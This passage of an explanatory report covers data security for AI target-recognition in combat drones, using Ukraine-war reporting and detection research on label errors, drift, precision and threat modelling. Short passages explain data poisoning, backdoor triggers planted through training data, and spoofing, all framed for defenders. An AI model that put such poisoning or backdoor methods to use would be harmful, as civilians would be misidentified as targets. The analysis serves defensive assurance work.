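# Securing the Data That AI in Combat Drones Depends On, from Planning to Retirement

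## What information a combat drone's AI uses and how its software is developed

A combat drone is an uncrewed aircraft that armed forces use to observe, to find targets or to strike them. Many fly under the continuous control of a remote pilot. A growing number also carry a small computer that runs artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules written by programmers. The software's information supply is all the data it learns from or acts on, and the channels through which those data arrive. A wrong label on a training image, an outdated map or a false satellite signal can cause a drone to miss an object, mistake it for something else or fly to the wrong place, even when its engines and code work correctly. These errors may harm civilians. Securing the information supply means keeping the data accurate, current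 and protected from tampering, from the first plan for a system until its retirement.

### What the AI does and where a person decides

Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that AI performs particular tasks within a mission but hardly ever the whole mission. These tasks include target recognition, in which the software detects something of interest in the sensor data, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and tracks it as it moves. Because jamming often blocks the satellite signal, AI is also used to navigate without it, with the onboard computer comparing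 the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain images. In the last stage of flight, the software steers the final approach after an operator has confirmed the target.

A speaker at CSIS's public event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* described a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that engineers attach to an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap aircraft that the pilot flies by its video feed. One Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, makes a version that costs $50 to $100.

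In Ukraine, a person usually picks the drone's target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment, described the process in an interview relayed in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026). The operator identifies the target by eye and marks it for the guidance software, which keeps following it if jamming cuts the link. Zhluktenko said every system now in the field keeps significant human involvement, above all in the choice of target. This is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026), which lists among the most common scenarios one in which the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on its mission logic. Zhluktenko may be counting the assignment of the area as human involvement.

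UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) explains two terms drone makers use for the human's role. A human "in the loop" takes direct part in the critical decision. A human "on the loop" watches while the system carries out some stages alone, and can step in. Watching requires a working link, so a drone that has lost its link to jamming has no human in or on the loop.

Russia appears to have gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, citing Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted aircraft and found enough computing power to run recognition software but no components for operator control. Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's journal, *The Strategist*, says new variants of two other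 Russian drones, the Geran and the Molniya, also use onboard AI for recognition and final guidance.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cited experts who considered these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. "Entirely" overstates the software's role, because operators had sent the drone to that particular filling station, according to The Insider's summary of the same reporting, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the object in the final stretch, and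 the drone then failed to get round a building. An assessor needs to distinguish the operators' choice of location from the software's choice of object, because a bad entry in a mission file and a bad classification by a model call for different checks.

### One image, from camera to flight controller

A camera measures the light at each point of a grid and outputs the measurements as numbers. Each frame holds millions of pixels. Real-time video runs at 30 frames a second or more, according to CSIS, so the onboard computer has at most about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The numbers go into an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and names the class of each. The model also gives each box a score for how strongly the pattern in the image matches the class. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold the developers set.

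What happens to the remaining boxes depends on the drone. If an operator has a video link, the boxes can appear on the screen, and the operator judges them and marks one object. In The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flips a switch at that point. One algorithm then follows the object from frame to frame while another controls the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline. On a drone that searches alone, nobody sees the boxes before the aircraft acts on them. The detector's output goes to the mission logic, which compares the object's class with a list of permitted objects, and then to the flight controller, which turns a desired direction into motor speeds.

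The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the computer compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier. This describes map-matching well but is less accurate for a neural-network detector, which ordinarily carries several million numbers produced by training rather than the reference photographs themselves. An inspector can open a map file and look for an error, but cannot find a wrong training image by reading the detector's numbers. Much of the work of securing a detector therefore has to happen before anyone installs it.

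### The five kinds of information

Labelled training data are images in which someone has drawn a box around each object and given it a class name. The images may come from combat footage, such as the 5 million frames that Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train on, or from open sources. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module whose makers trained it on open-source data, has classes ranging from tanks and infantry to civilian cars and minivans, so only the label distinguishes a lawful target from a civilian vehicle.

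A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained and that developers adapt to a new task. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own frontline data. This method saves time and money, which matters for a drone that will fly only once. It also brings in whatever the first developer's data contained, which the new owner has usually never seen.

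Mission data are the maps, routes, object lists, restrictions and settings that a crew loads before a flight or sends during it. A single mission can require a lot of data. The flight path of a Ukrainian long-range drone usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, according to CSIS, and one operator described a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. Mission data change from flight to flight, so reviewers have hours to check them, compared with weeks for a training set.

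Live sensor readings come from the drone's surroundings during flight, through its cameras, its satellite-navigation receiver and the inertial unit that measures its acceleration and rotation. No one can approve these readings in advance, and an enemy can interfere with them without breaking into any computer, for instance by spoofing (sending a receiver a false signal that it processes as real).

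After a flight, developers can use the returned video, logs and operators' notes on what the drone encountered to train the next model. Most of the Ukrainian ministry's training frames came from such records, through its DELTA combat system. An error in a flight's records can therefore end up in the software used on later flights.

### How a detector learns

Training begins with a model whose internal numbers, its parameters, are no good yet for the task. The computer shows it a labelled image, compares the boxes and classes it produces with the correct ones, and expresses the difference as a single number, the error. It does this over many images and then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average:

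average error = (1/n) × [error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example n]

After many thousands of rounds, the average error stops falling by much, and the developers keep the current parameters. The procedure only fits the model's outputs to the examples as closely as possible, without any built-in concept of a truck.

In a simplified example, a rule has one adjustable number, a length L. It classifies any vehicle longer than L metres as a truck and anything shorter as a car. The training examples are cars of 4, 4.5 and 5 metres and trucks of 7, 8 and 9. Any L between 5 and 7 makes no errors, and training might set L to 6. Suppose someone then changes the label on the 7-metre truck to "car". The old rule now gets one of the six examples wrong, while any L between 7 and 8 gets none wrong, so training moves L to about 7.5. The rule then classifies a real truck of 7.2 metres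 as a car, even though nobody has changed the program and the rule matches the label on every training example.

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, states that because models learn their decision logic from data, an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Deliberate alteration of training data, known as data poisoning, can go unnoticed when errors are averaged over all examples, since a hundred wrong answers among 100,000 change the overall error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

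Developers test a detector on images it did not train on, and they need at least two figures to measure its performance. Suppose a test area holds 100 vehicles and the detector makes 80 reports, of which 60 are correct and 20 are false. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the objects present that it reports, is 60/100, or 60%, because it misses 40 vehicles. Developers can trade one figure against the other by changing the score threshold. If a higher threshold leaves 50 reports, 45 of them correct, precision rises to 90% and recall drops to 45%.

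Published claims often give recall or precision but not both. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its system detects 70% of all enemy targets in drone video. This is a recall figure, and the announcement does not give precision, so readers cannot tell whether the false reports are few or outnumber the true ones. Bondar's study contains the often-repeated finding that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That rate measures how many engagements succeed, rather than recall or precision, and a drone can fly accurately to an object that someone has misidentified.

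### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and provenance

US intelligence agencies define data security as protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction", and NSA adopts this definition. Security engineers usually classify these harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. The Insider reports that researchers who examined a computing module from Russian drone wreckage found it unencrypted and could read terrain images and code listing the classes of object the system had learned to attack. An opponent with such a list knows what to hide and what to imitate. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software for this reason.

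Data has integrity if no one has altered it without authorisation. If someone deletes a hospital from a drone's list of restricted places while the file is on its way from the planning office to the airfield, the file has lost its integrity, even though it still opens normally. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The crew can detect the deletion by comparing the file's hash with the original value, provided that the intruder could not replace that value too. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a particular key approved the file.

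Availability means that data arrive when the drone needs them. Jamming by either side can directly disrupt this. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed them. For a training image, it would list the camera, the date, the person who labelled the objects in it, and every later crop or resize. If developers discover that one labeller regularly confused two vehicles, they can use this record to find every image that person handled. Without it, they must recheck the whole set or accept that some labels may be wrong.

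Data can have all of these properties and still be false. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks as decoys. A reconnaissance drone photographs one, an analyst labels it "tank" in good faith, and the unit signs the file and stores it with a complete history. The hash matches and the signature verifies, so the image is authentic in the sense that it matches its record, but the label is wrong. NSA acknowledges that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured notes on a file's origin and edits, help establish that content is authentic but cannot alone establish that it is true. Content can also be true when its authenticity cannot be proven, as when a photograph from social media shows exactly what it seems to show but nobody can prove where it came from. Cryptographic checks can establish authenticity with little effort and almost beyond dispute, but checking truth requires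 a second source or a person who can recognize a decoy.

### The six stages of development

NSA (2025) released the guidance on 22 May 2025. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for any organisation that uses AI in daily work, but NSA called it critically relevant to system owners in the Department of Defense and the defence industry. It recommends practices but includes no measurements of how well each one works on an aircraft.

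The agencies take their six stages from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and link three data risks to them. The first is the data supply chain, because data and models from outside may already be wrong when they arrive, whether by accident or by design. The second is malicious modification, which is deliberate tampering wherever it occurs. The third is data drift, in which operating data change and no longer resemble the training data. Drift can happen without anyone tampering with the data, such as when snow falls or an army repaints its vehicles. The categories overlap, since a poisoned dataset from a contractor is both a supply chain risk and a malicious modification.

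| Stage | Nearest step in ordinary software | What happens to a drone's data | Risks that NSA assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Requirements and design | The team decides which data the system needs and who may change them | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Choosing outside code libraries, at best | People gather, label and clean images | Supply chain, malicious modification |
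| Build and use model | Writing and compiling code | Developers train a model or adapt a pretrained one | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Verify and validate | Testing | Testers measure the detector on images kept out of training | Supply chain, malicious modification |
| Deploy and use | Release and installation | Crews load the model and the mission data | Supply chain, malicious modification, drift |
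| Operate and monitor | Operation and maintenance | Units send back records, and developers look for drift | Supply chain, malicious modification, drift |

The comparison with ordinary software is weakest in the second row. A conventional program's rules are written in code that a reviewer can read line by line, whereas a detector learns much of its behaviour from the collected images. An organisation that guards its code but leaves its image store open to every contractor therefore exposes the more important of the two.

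Fixing a trained model also differs from fixing conventional software, where a programmer edits the faulty line and can often tell what else the edit affects. If a detector confuses two vehicles, its developer has to change the training examples and train it again, and the new parameters may change how it behaves on objects it previously handled correctly. For this reason, NSA asks for verification and validation every time new data or user feedback enters the model, and for those data to get the same protection as the original training set.

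Developers have little time for that in wartime. CSIS found that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type, and then updates all its stations remotely. Developers of drone detectors also retrain them often to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. At that pace, a team may repeat the six stages many times a year, and each time someone has to check new data within days.

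## How data quality determines what a drone detects

A team that retrains its detector every few weeks mostly has to catch ordinary mistakes, such as an annotator overlooking a vehicle, two cameras pointing in slightly different directions, or all the training flights taking place in July. Armed forces publish few measurements of how much such defects harm detection, so most of the available figures come from civilian research on street scenes, weeds and aerial photographs. The mechanisms apply to combat drones better than the exact numbers do.

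The usual measure in this research is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall in one number. Testers lower the detector's score threshold step by step, note the precision at each level of recall and take the average. If there are several classes, they average over those as well. A reported box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled box enough, and testers measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

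IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

A perfect match gives 1, and most testers require at least 0.5.

### Missing and wrong labels

Training treats any object the annotator didn't box as background. Suppose an image shows ten trucks and the annotator boxed six. Whenever the model reports one of the other four, its error goes up, and training adjusts the parameters so that the model reports fewer objects that look like them. People tend to overlook small, crowded and half-hidden objects, so a detector learns to ignore them.

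*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) measured how often objects are left unlabelled in four public image collections used to train and compare detectors. Annotators went over each image three times to mark every object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, and by 5% and 9% in the other two. However, KITTI's original annotators had marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled on purpose.

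Missing boxes amount to 44% of COCO's original labels if every object counts, but 7% if the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed. Under the stricter rule, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four collections. Counting every object is probably more relevant for a drone, since many of the objects it films are far smaller than 40 pixels.

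Penquitt and colleagues then scored existing detectors against the completed labels. A detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from an AP of 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes its classes from text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects that nobody had labelled. Part of the first detector's fall comes from the "don't care" regions, but the contrast is what one would expect if it had learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out. An incomplete test set would have hidden this, which matters in acceptance testing.

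Wrong class names are rarer, below 1% of labels in three of the four collections, but they do disproportionate harm. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) describes an experiment on KITTI in which researchers randomly changed the class of 20% of labelled objects, then corrected most of the changes automatically. About 96% of the class labels were then right, but the detector trained on them reached an AP of 42.6, compared with 47.2 for the original labels.

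A mixture of errors has a larger effect. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026) put 10% artificial errors into the labels of four weed datasets: missing boxes, invented boxes, shifted boxes and wrong classes. They trained a detector with only 3 million parameters, small enough for a cheap onboard computer. On one dataset, the detector had 55% recall and 64% precision when trained on the labels with errors, compared with 66% and 73% when trained on labels that people had checked. These figures are only indicative, because the paper reports the same 66% and 73% for human-checked labels in one table and for the team's automatic correction in another.

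Attempts to correct labels can miss errors and introduce new ones. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, found 228 pedestrians without a box and 156 with a badly placed one in 1,497 images that had 896 original pedestrian labels. The researchers also tested software that compares a detector's output with the labels and proposes likely errors for people to review. It missed up to 66% of the errors, depending on the counting rule, mainly because the detectors behind it had missed the same people. When annotators answered only whether a box held a pedestrian, they introduced more errors than they removed. This review took about 38 seconds of work per box, compared with about 125 seconds for the careful procedure. A contractor's assurance that it has "cleaned" a dataset therefore means little without error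 rates measured before and after.

### Badly placed boxes and misaligned cameras

A badly placed bounding box trains the detector on the wrong pixels. If half the box falls beside the vehicle, the detector learns to associate the class name partly with road or grass. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* reports that misplaced boxes and wrong class labels did comparable damage.

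The same error in a box's position lowers its IoU more when the object is small. Shifting a box of 100 by 100 pixels sideways by 5 pixels leaves its IoU with the correct box at 0.90. The same shift lowers the IoU of a 12 by 12 pixel box to 0.41, which is below the usual minimum, so a tester would count the box as a miss.

Drones that carry a visible and a thermal camera constantly produce such shifts. The two cameras sit a few centimetres apart, have different fields of view and rarely take pictures at exactly the same moment. If one lags by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres between the two images. Annotators usually label only one image of each pair and copy the boxes to the other, where they may land on empty ground. When the software merges the two images, it combines the heat of the car with the colour of the road beside it.

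Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection*, studied this in 6,125 pairs of thermal and visible images of people and riders, filmed from drones. The average object measured 11.7 pixels. The annotators had labelled only the thermal images, so the team labelled 1,200 of the visible ones to see how far off the boxes were. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, boxes copied from the thermal images scored 23 against the correct ones. Software that moved the boxes during training raised that score to 48 and the detector's average precision (AP) from 40.9 to 43.1. Aligning the image features as well raised AP to 43.6.

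These gains are modest, and even the corrected boxes were far from right. On a separate set of drone images of vehicles, the same detector scored 76.5 overall and 70.6 on the pairs with the largest shifts. Misalignment may not explain the whole difference, because the team also trained the second version on only about a third as many images. An assessor can use the study's method, which is to label both images in a sample of pairs by hand and measure the distance between the boxes, since a statement that the cameras are "calibrated" does not cover objects in motion.

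### Near-duplicate frames

A drone that hovers over a parked truck for ten seconds records 300 nearly identical frames at the usual 30 frames per second. In the average training error, this truck counts 300 times as much as one that appears in a single photograph. Training can therefore lower the average error by fitting the detector to that one truck's particular paint, shadow and background. If the developers also shuffle the frames before setting some aside for testing, the test set contains near copies of the training images and the test score is too high.

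Aerial photographs have the same problem when developers cut them into overlapping pieces. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 2.68 million small images of Utah cut from 40 large ones. Without overlap, about 816,000 pieces of that size would cover the 40 photographs, so the average patch of ground appears in more than three pieces. Fewer than 1% of the training pieces contain a vehicle. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of variety. The study tests adaptation to new terrain, and its results do not isolate the harm from overlap.

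Ukraine's training collection contains 5 million frames, which would last about 46 hours if played at 30 frames a second. The frames may well come from thousands of separate flights, but the ministry's announcement does not give the number of flights, places or individual vehicles. An assessor would need those figures more than the frame count.

### Unfamiliar seasons and terrain

A detector learns whatever separates objects from the background in its training images, and that difference may disappear in winter. *SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection on rural roads, trained several models on 10,000 summer frames in which white roadside posts stood out against green fields. In heavy snow, the posts were white on white, and the accuracy of two of the models fell to about 5%.

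The effect of weather on detection is hard to measure because summer and winter recordings usually differ in other ways too. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, avoided this problem by rendering the same computer-generated city scenes repeatedly, with the same camera position and object, and changing only the season and weather. The study covers detecting drones rather than detecting objects from them, but its detectors belong to the YOLO family, which developers in Ukraine also adapt. On average across these detectors, snow raised the share of missed objects by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. The share of false reports hardly changed.

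That pattern is dangerous because the operator can't see it on the screen. When a detector misses more objects, it shows fewer boxes, just as it would over an emptier landscape. A burst of false alarms in the first snowfall, by contrast, would alert the operator to a problem within minutes.

Terrain has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues trained four types of detector on aerial photographs of a district in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah with the same ground resolution. AP ranged from 53 to 63. Adding artificial images in the style of Utah raised it to between 69 and 75. Some of the original shortfall may have occurred because Utah is harder in general, but the improvement indicates that much of it came from the unfamiliar setting. General-purpose detectors that accept any class name as text scored only 9 to 18 on the same photographs, so a developer who adapts a pretrained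 model cannot assume that broad training on everyday pictures covers the view from above.

Thermal cameras help at night but do not solve the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in weather, altitude and sensor within and between infrared drone datasets. These differences make it hard for a detector trained on one dataset to work on another. Data drift can cause the same mismatch between training data and what the drone records after deployment.

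### Poor sensor images

If a camera's resolution is too low, or a program shrinks the image before storing it, the image lacks the detail that distinguishes a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and training cannot recover that detail.

The best military example is *Deep Mix* (Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained several models to sort sonar images of the Baltic seabed into mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks. They divided 1,299 images from the Finnish Navy into ten parts and tested the models on each part in turn after training them on the other nine. The highest accuracy, 73.3%, came from combining three models and merging mines and mine-like objects into one class.

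The paper concludes that such images can still help a sonar operator. Vasankari (2026) is blunter in *War Machine Learning*, a University of Turku dissertation, and judges the models too unreliable for operational use because the dataset was very small and the images came from a system that had already processed them for display. That processing lowered their resolution and left the objects' positions inexact. The experiment cannot show whether the dataset's size or the processing mattered more. A comparison with the raw sonar recordings would have shown this, but it requires a system that keeps those recordings. Operators had already identified the objects as part of their normal work, and Vasankari argues that navies lose the value of this work when their systems don't store it in a form developers can use.

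Drone software often degrades its own images in a similar way to save time. Lenhard and colleagues tested this on real photographs that they shrank to 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size. Even their best detector missed 74% of the smallest objects. When they cut each photograph into overlapping tiles and processed these at higher resolution, the miss rate fell to 43%. But the share of detections that were false rose from 24% to 43%, and processing time rose from 12 to more than 50 milliseconds per image. Real-time video allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, so a drone with the same hardware could not process every frame this way.

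### When more data helps

Developers often answer complaints about data quality by promising more data. More data works for errors that are random and independent. Suppose annotators give one vehicle in ten the wrong class at random, and training in effect follows the majority among similar examples. The majority is wrong about 3% of the time with three examples and about 0.03% of the time with eleven.

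In the weed experiment by Yu and colleagues, larger training sets showed no sign of greater resistance to errors. The sets ranged from 593 to 4,368 images, and the same 10% error rate lowered AP by between 8 and 9 points for each of them. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of size.

More data does not help when the errors share a cause. If the labelling instructions lead every annotator to mark a certain civilian pickup as a military vehicle, more images of that pickup add more wrong labels. The same problem occurs if every annotator skips distant vehicles. An attacker who poisons the data creates this problem deliberately by choosing errors that all bias the model in the same direction. Extra frames of the same truck add almost no new information, and extra images from a blurred camera are also blurred.

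New data can fill a gap in coverage if it comes from the missing conditions. To separate this effect from that of dataset size, Lenhard and colleagues replaced some of their general training images with an equal number showing varied weather and seasons. Results improved most on recordings from two fixed cameras, where the seasons matched those in the new images. On larger and more varied public datasets there was no consistent benefit, apparently because the detector lost about as much from the removed images as it gained from the new ones. The weather images worked best when they were added to the general images instead of replacing them. Another million frames are therefore of little use until the supplier says where, when and with which sensor they were taken, and how many of their labels are wrong.

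### What a 70% detection rate leaves out

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports 70% recall for real-time detection. If that figure is accurate, its system misses three in ten enemy targets, so a screen that shows no targets does not prove that an area is clear.

The figure comes from software in the DELTA combat system, which analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. That software probably runs on far larger computers than a drone can carry, so the figure does not apply to an onboard detector. The ministry gives no separate results for snow, fog or different altitudes, or for tanks and infantry, although a person seen from above covers far fewer pixels than a tank.

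It is equally unclear how the ministry counted. Calculating recall requires a list of every target present, and in combat footage that list comes from annotators, who also miss objects. Suppose 1,000 targets are present and the annotators mark 800. A system that finds 560 of those 800 has a measured recall of 70%. If it finds only 40 of the 200 harder targets that the annotators missed, its true recall is 60%.

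Detection rates also depend on the unit counted. A system that finds a vehicle in only 20% of the frames that show it would find it at least once in ten frames 89% of the time, if the frames were independent. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but "70% of targets" could describe quite different detectors depending on whether the ministry counted frames or vehicles.

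The missing precision figure matters most, because at 100,000 streams a month, one false report per stream would produce more than 3,000 false reports a day. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the objects in its training data, but does not say how many civilian vehicles the data include or how often the system confuses them with military ones.

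### Why rare targets produce many false reports

False alarms matter most where military objects are rare. Imagine an area with 10,000 objects that a detector might report, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian vehicles, farm machines, sheds and the like. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it reports 90 of the 100 military objects. It also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 99 objects. Of its 189 reports, 90 are correct, and its precision is 48%. In general:

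precision = (military share × recall) ÷ (military share × recall + civilian share × false-flag rate)

| False-flag rate | Correct reports | False reports | Precision | Objects handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 3% | 90 | 297 | 23% | 96.9% |

The last column counts every object that the detector correctly reports or correctly ignores. A supplier could truthfully advertise the detector in the middle row as "99% accurate", although more than half of the boxes on the screen would mark non-military objects. If a change of terrain or a lower score threshold raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 3%, this accuracy drops by only two points, while the number of civilian objects reported as military triples. Better recall hardly helps, since even a detector that found all 100 military objects would have a precision of only 50%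 at a false-flag rate of 1%. Replacing the 90% recall with the Ukrainian ministry's 70% gives a precision of 41% at that rate and 88% at a rate of 0.1%, so the published figure could describe either a poor system or a good one.

Precision also depends on where the drone flies. Near the front, 1,000 of the 10,000 objects might be military. The same detector, with the same recall and a false-flag rate of 1%, would make 900 correct reports and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. An operator who learned to trust the display there would find about half the boxes wrong over a town, even though the software had not changed.

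Operators may not notice, according to Vasankari's dissertation, because commanders deploy a system only if they believe it is highly reliable, and that belief discourages operators from questioning it, as human oversight requires. Vasankari proposes that operators stop second-guessing each decision and supply context that the software lacks. That could work for a system shown to outperform people at the task, but it would be reckless at a precision of 48%, because about half of the system's reports are wrong and the operator's doubt is the main protection for civilians.

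That protection has limits. If an operator rejects two-thirds of the false reports, 33 civilian objects remain marked as military at a false-flag rate of 1%, and 99 remain at 3%. The detector with the 1% rate would also leave 99 if nobody checked its reports. A drone that acts without a link has no operator to reject false reports.

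## Planning: data inventory, threats and acceptance criteria

Some data problems cannot be fixed once collection has begun. Images taken in summer contain no snow, and a system that stores only processed sonar pictures has discarded the raw recordings. A programme therefore has to decide before collecting any data what the drone is for, which data it needs and who owns them, who could alter or steal them, how bad each failure would be, and what evidence each later stage must produce.

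### Intended use, data sources and owners

A statement of intended use specifies the objects the drone must report, the conditions in which it flies, who acts on its reports and which uses the programme rules out. For example, a hypothetical unarmed reconnaissance drone reports trucks and armoured vehicles to an operator. It flies by day from April to November, 100 to 300 metres above farmland and villages. Commanders may not order a strike based on its report alone.

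Each limit determines what data the team needs. The team can do without snow images if units actually keep the drone grounded in winter. It needs images of villages, where military vehicles are rare. The statement should also give the expected share of military vehicles in each setting, since precision depends on it.

The team then lists every source of data and gives each one an owner, who decides who may change the data and is responsible for errors. The owner should be a post rather than a named person, since officers and engineers change jobs long before a drone is retired.

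### Threat modelling from attacks and from assets

Threat modelling means working out how someone could steal, alter or withhold the things a system depends on. A team can start from known attacks or from the assets it wants to protect.

The American non-profit MITRE compiles ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, from real incidents and demonstrations by security researchers. The team takes one attack from the catalogue and checks whether each step could succeed against its own system. This keeps the discussion focused on what attackers can do. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out two weaknesses in this method. The team has to re-examine the system for every new attack, and it has to see inside every stage of development, which is rarely possible with a bought-in model. A catalogue also omits unpublished attacks, and hostile states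 have little reason to publish theirs.

The three Intel researchers prefer to start from assets, which they sort into eight types, including datasets, model parameters, inputs and test results. Test results are easy to forget, but a report that a detector fails in fog would be worth stealing. For each asset, the team records how much an outsider could read or change. The researchers use the term "contribute" for cases where an outsider can add data to a collection but cannot read or change the rest. If a team trains on pictures from social media, anyone who posts pictures may be able to contribute to the training set, however well the team guards its image store.

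The team then compares this record with what each attack requires. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a sign chosen by the attacker. To use one, the attacker must contribute to the training data and later get the sign into an input. The owner of an office system might be able to keep the sign out, but a drone's camera films whatever the enemy puts in front of it. The drone's developers therefore have to concentrate on the training data or add an independent source, such as a second sensor, to check the model's output.

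Starting from assets also has gaps, because the method misses anything the team forgot to list, and the team still needs a catalogue to see which combinations of access are dangerous. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team justify its trust in bought-in parts by the producer's reputation or the model's wide use, although a popular model can spread the same flaw to all its users. They illustrate the method with a document-search system and a coding assistant, but do not measure whether it finds more threats than a catalogue does. They advise combining the two approaches, but both start with an adversary, so the team itself has to add honest mistakes, such as vehicles left unlabelled, to the list.

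### Ranking the consequences

*Analysis of AI powered attacks and protection of UAV assets* (Veprytska and Kharchenko, 2024) rates the likelihood and severity of threats to a mine-detecting drone as low, medium or high, then estimates how far countermeasures would lower each rating. The ratings are provisional judgements, but the list of threats is useful in itself because it covers operators, ground stations, radio links and cloud storage, which a team of model developers could easily leave out.

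Many organisations multiply the likelihood and severity ratings, which can mislead. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster both score 3. The deletion of a hospital from the list of restricted places could then rank equal to a jammed video link that only sends the drone home. It is safer to sort threats by severity first, with harm to civilians at the top, and then by likelihood within each level. Likelihood is also the less reliable estimate, because an enemy can choose whichever route the defenders have neglected.

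### An inventory for the reconnaissance drone

| Source | Owner | Threat | Consequence | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | Head of the data office | Annotators overlook small vehicles; an outsider plants altered pictures in open sources | High: the drone misses vehicles or reports civilian ones as military | Label check on a random sample; record of each image's origin |
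| Pretrained model | Lead model developer | The supplier's data contained errors or a backdoor | High: the model fails only in conditions that nobody tested | Supplier's list of datasets and parts; the buyer's own test results |
| Map and list of restricted places | Mission planning officer | An entry is out of date, or someone alters the file on its way to the airfield | High: the drone enters a restricted area or reports a protected site as a target | Date of the last review; digital signature that the aircraft verifies |
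| Camera and satellite-navigation readings | Flight systems engineer | Spoofing, jamming or a dirty lens | Medium: reports carry the wrong position | Test flights in which the drone notices that its sensors disagree and warns the operator |
| Returned video and operators' notes | Unit intelligence officer | Theft; wrong notes enter the next training set | Medium: the enemy learns what the drone can see, and errors spread to the next model | Access log; the same label check as for new training images |

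The fourth row ranks as medium only because commanders are not allowed to order a strike on the drone's report alone. If they dropped that limit, a false position could lead to a strike on a village, and the row would rank as high. The team therefore has to revise the inventory whenever the intended use changes. A full inventory would have more rows, including one for the test images, whose owner should not report to the people who train the model.

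### Rewriting "high-quality data"

The last column of the inventory defines the acceptance gates. A model or dataset may pass a gate only after someone has shown the required evidence. The programme should set the thresholds before it sees any results, because a team close to a deadline will be tempted to accept whatever it has.

Suppose the contract merely requires "high-quality data". A supplier could point to five million frames, to sharp pictures or to a certificate from its labelling firm, and the buyer would have no grounds for rejecting any of them. A version that people can check might read:

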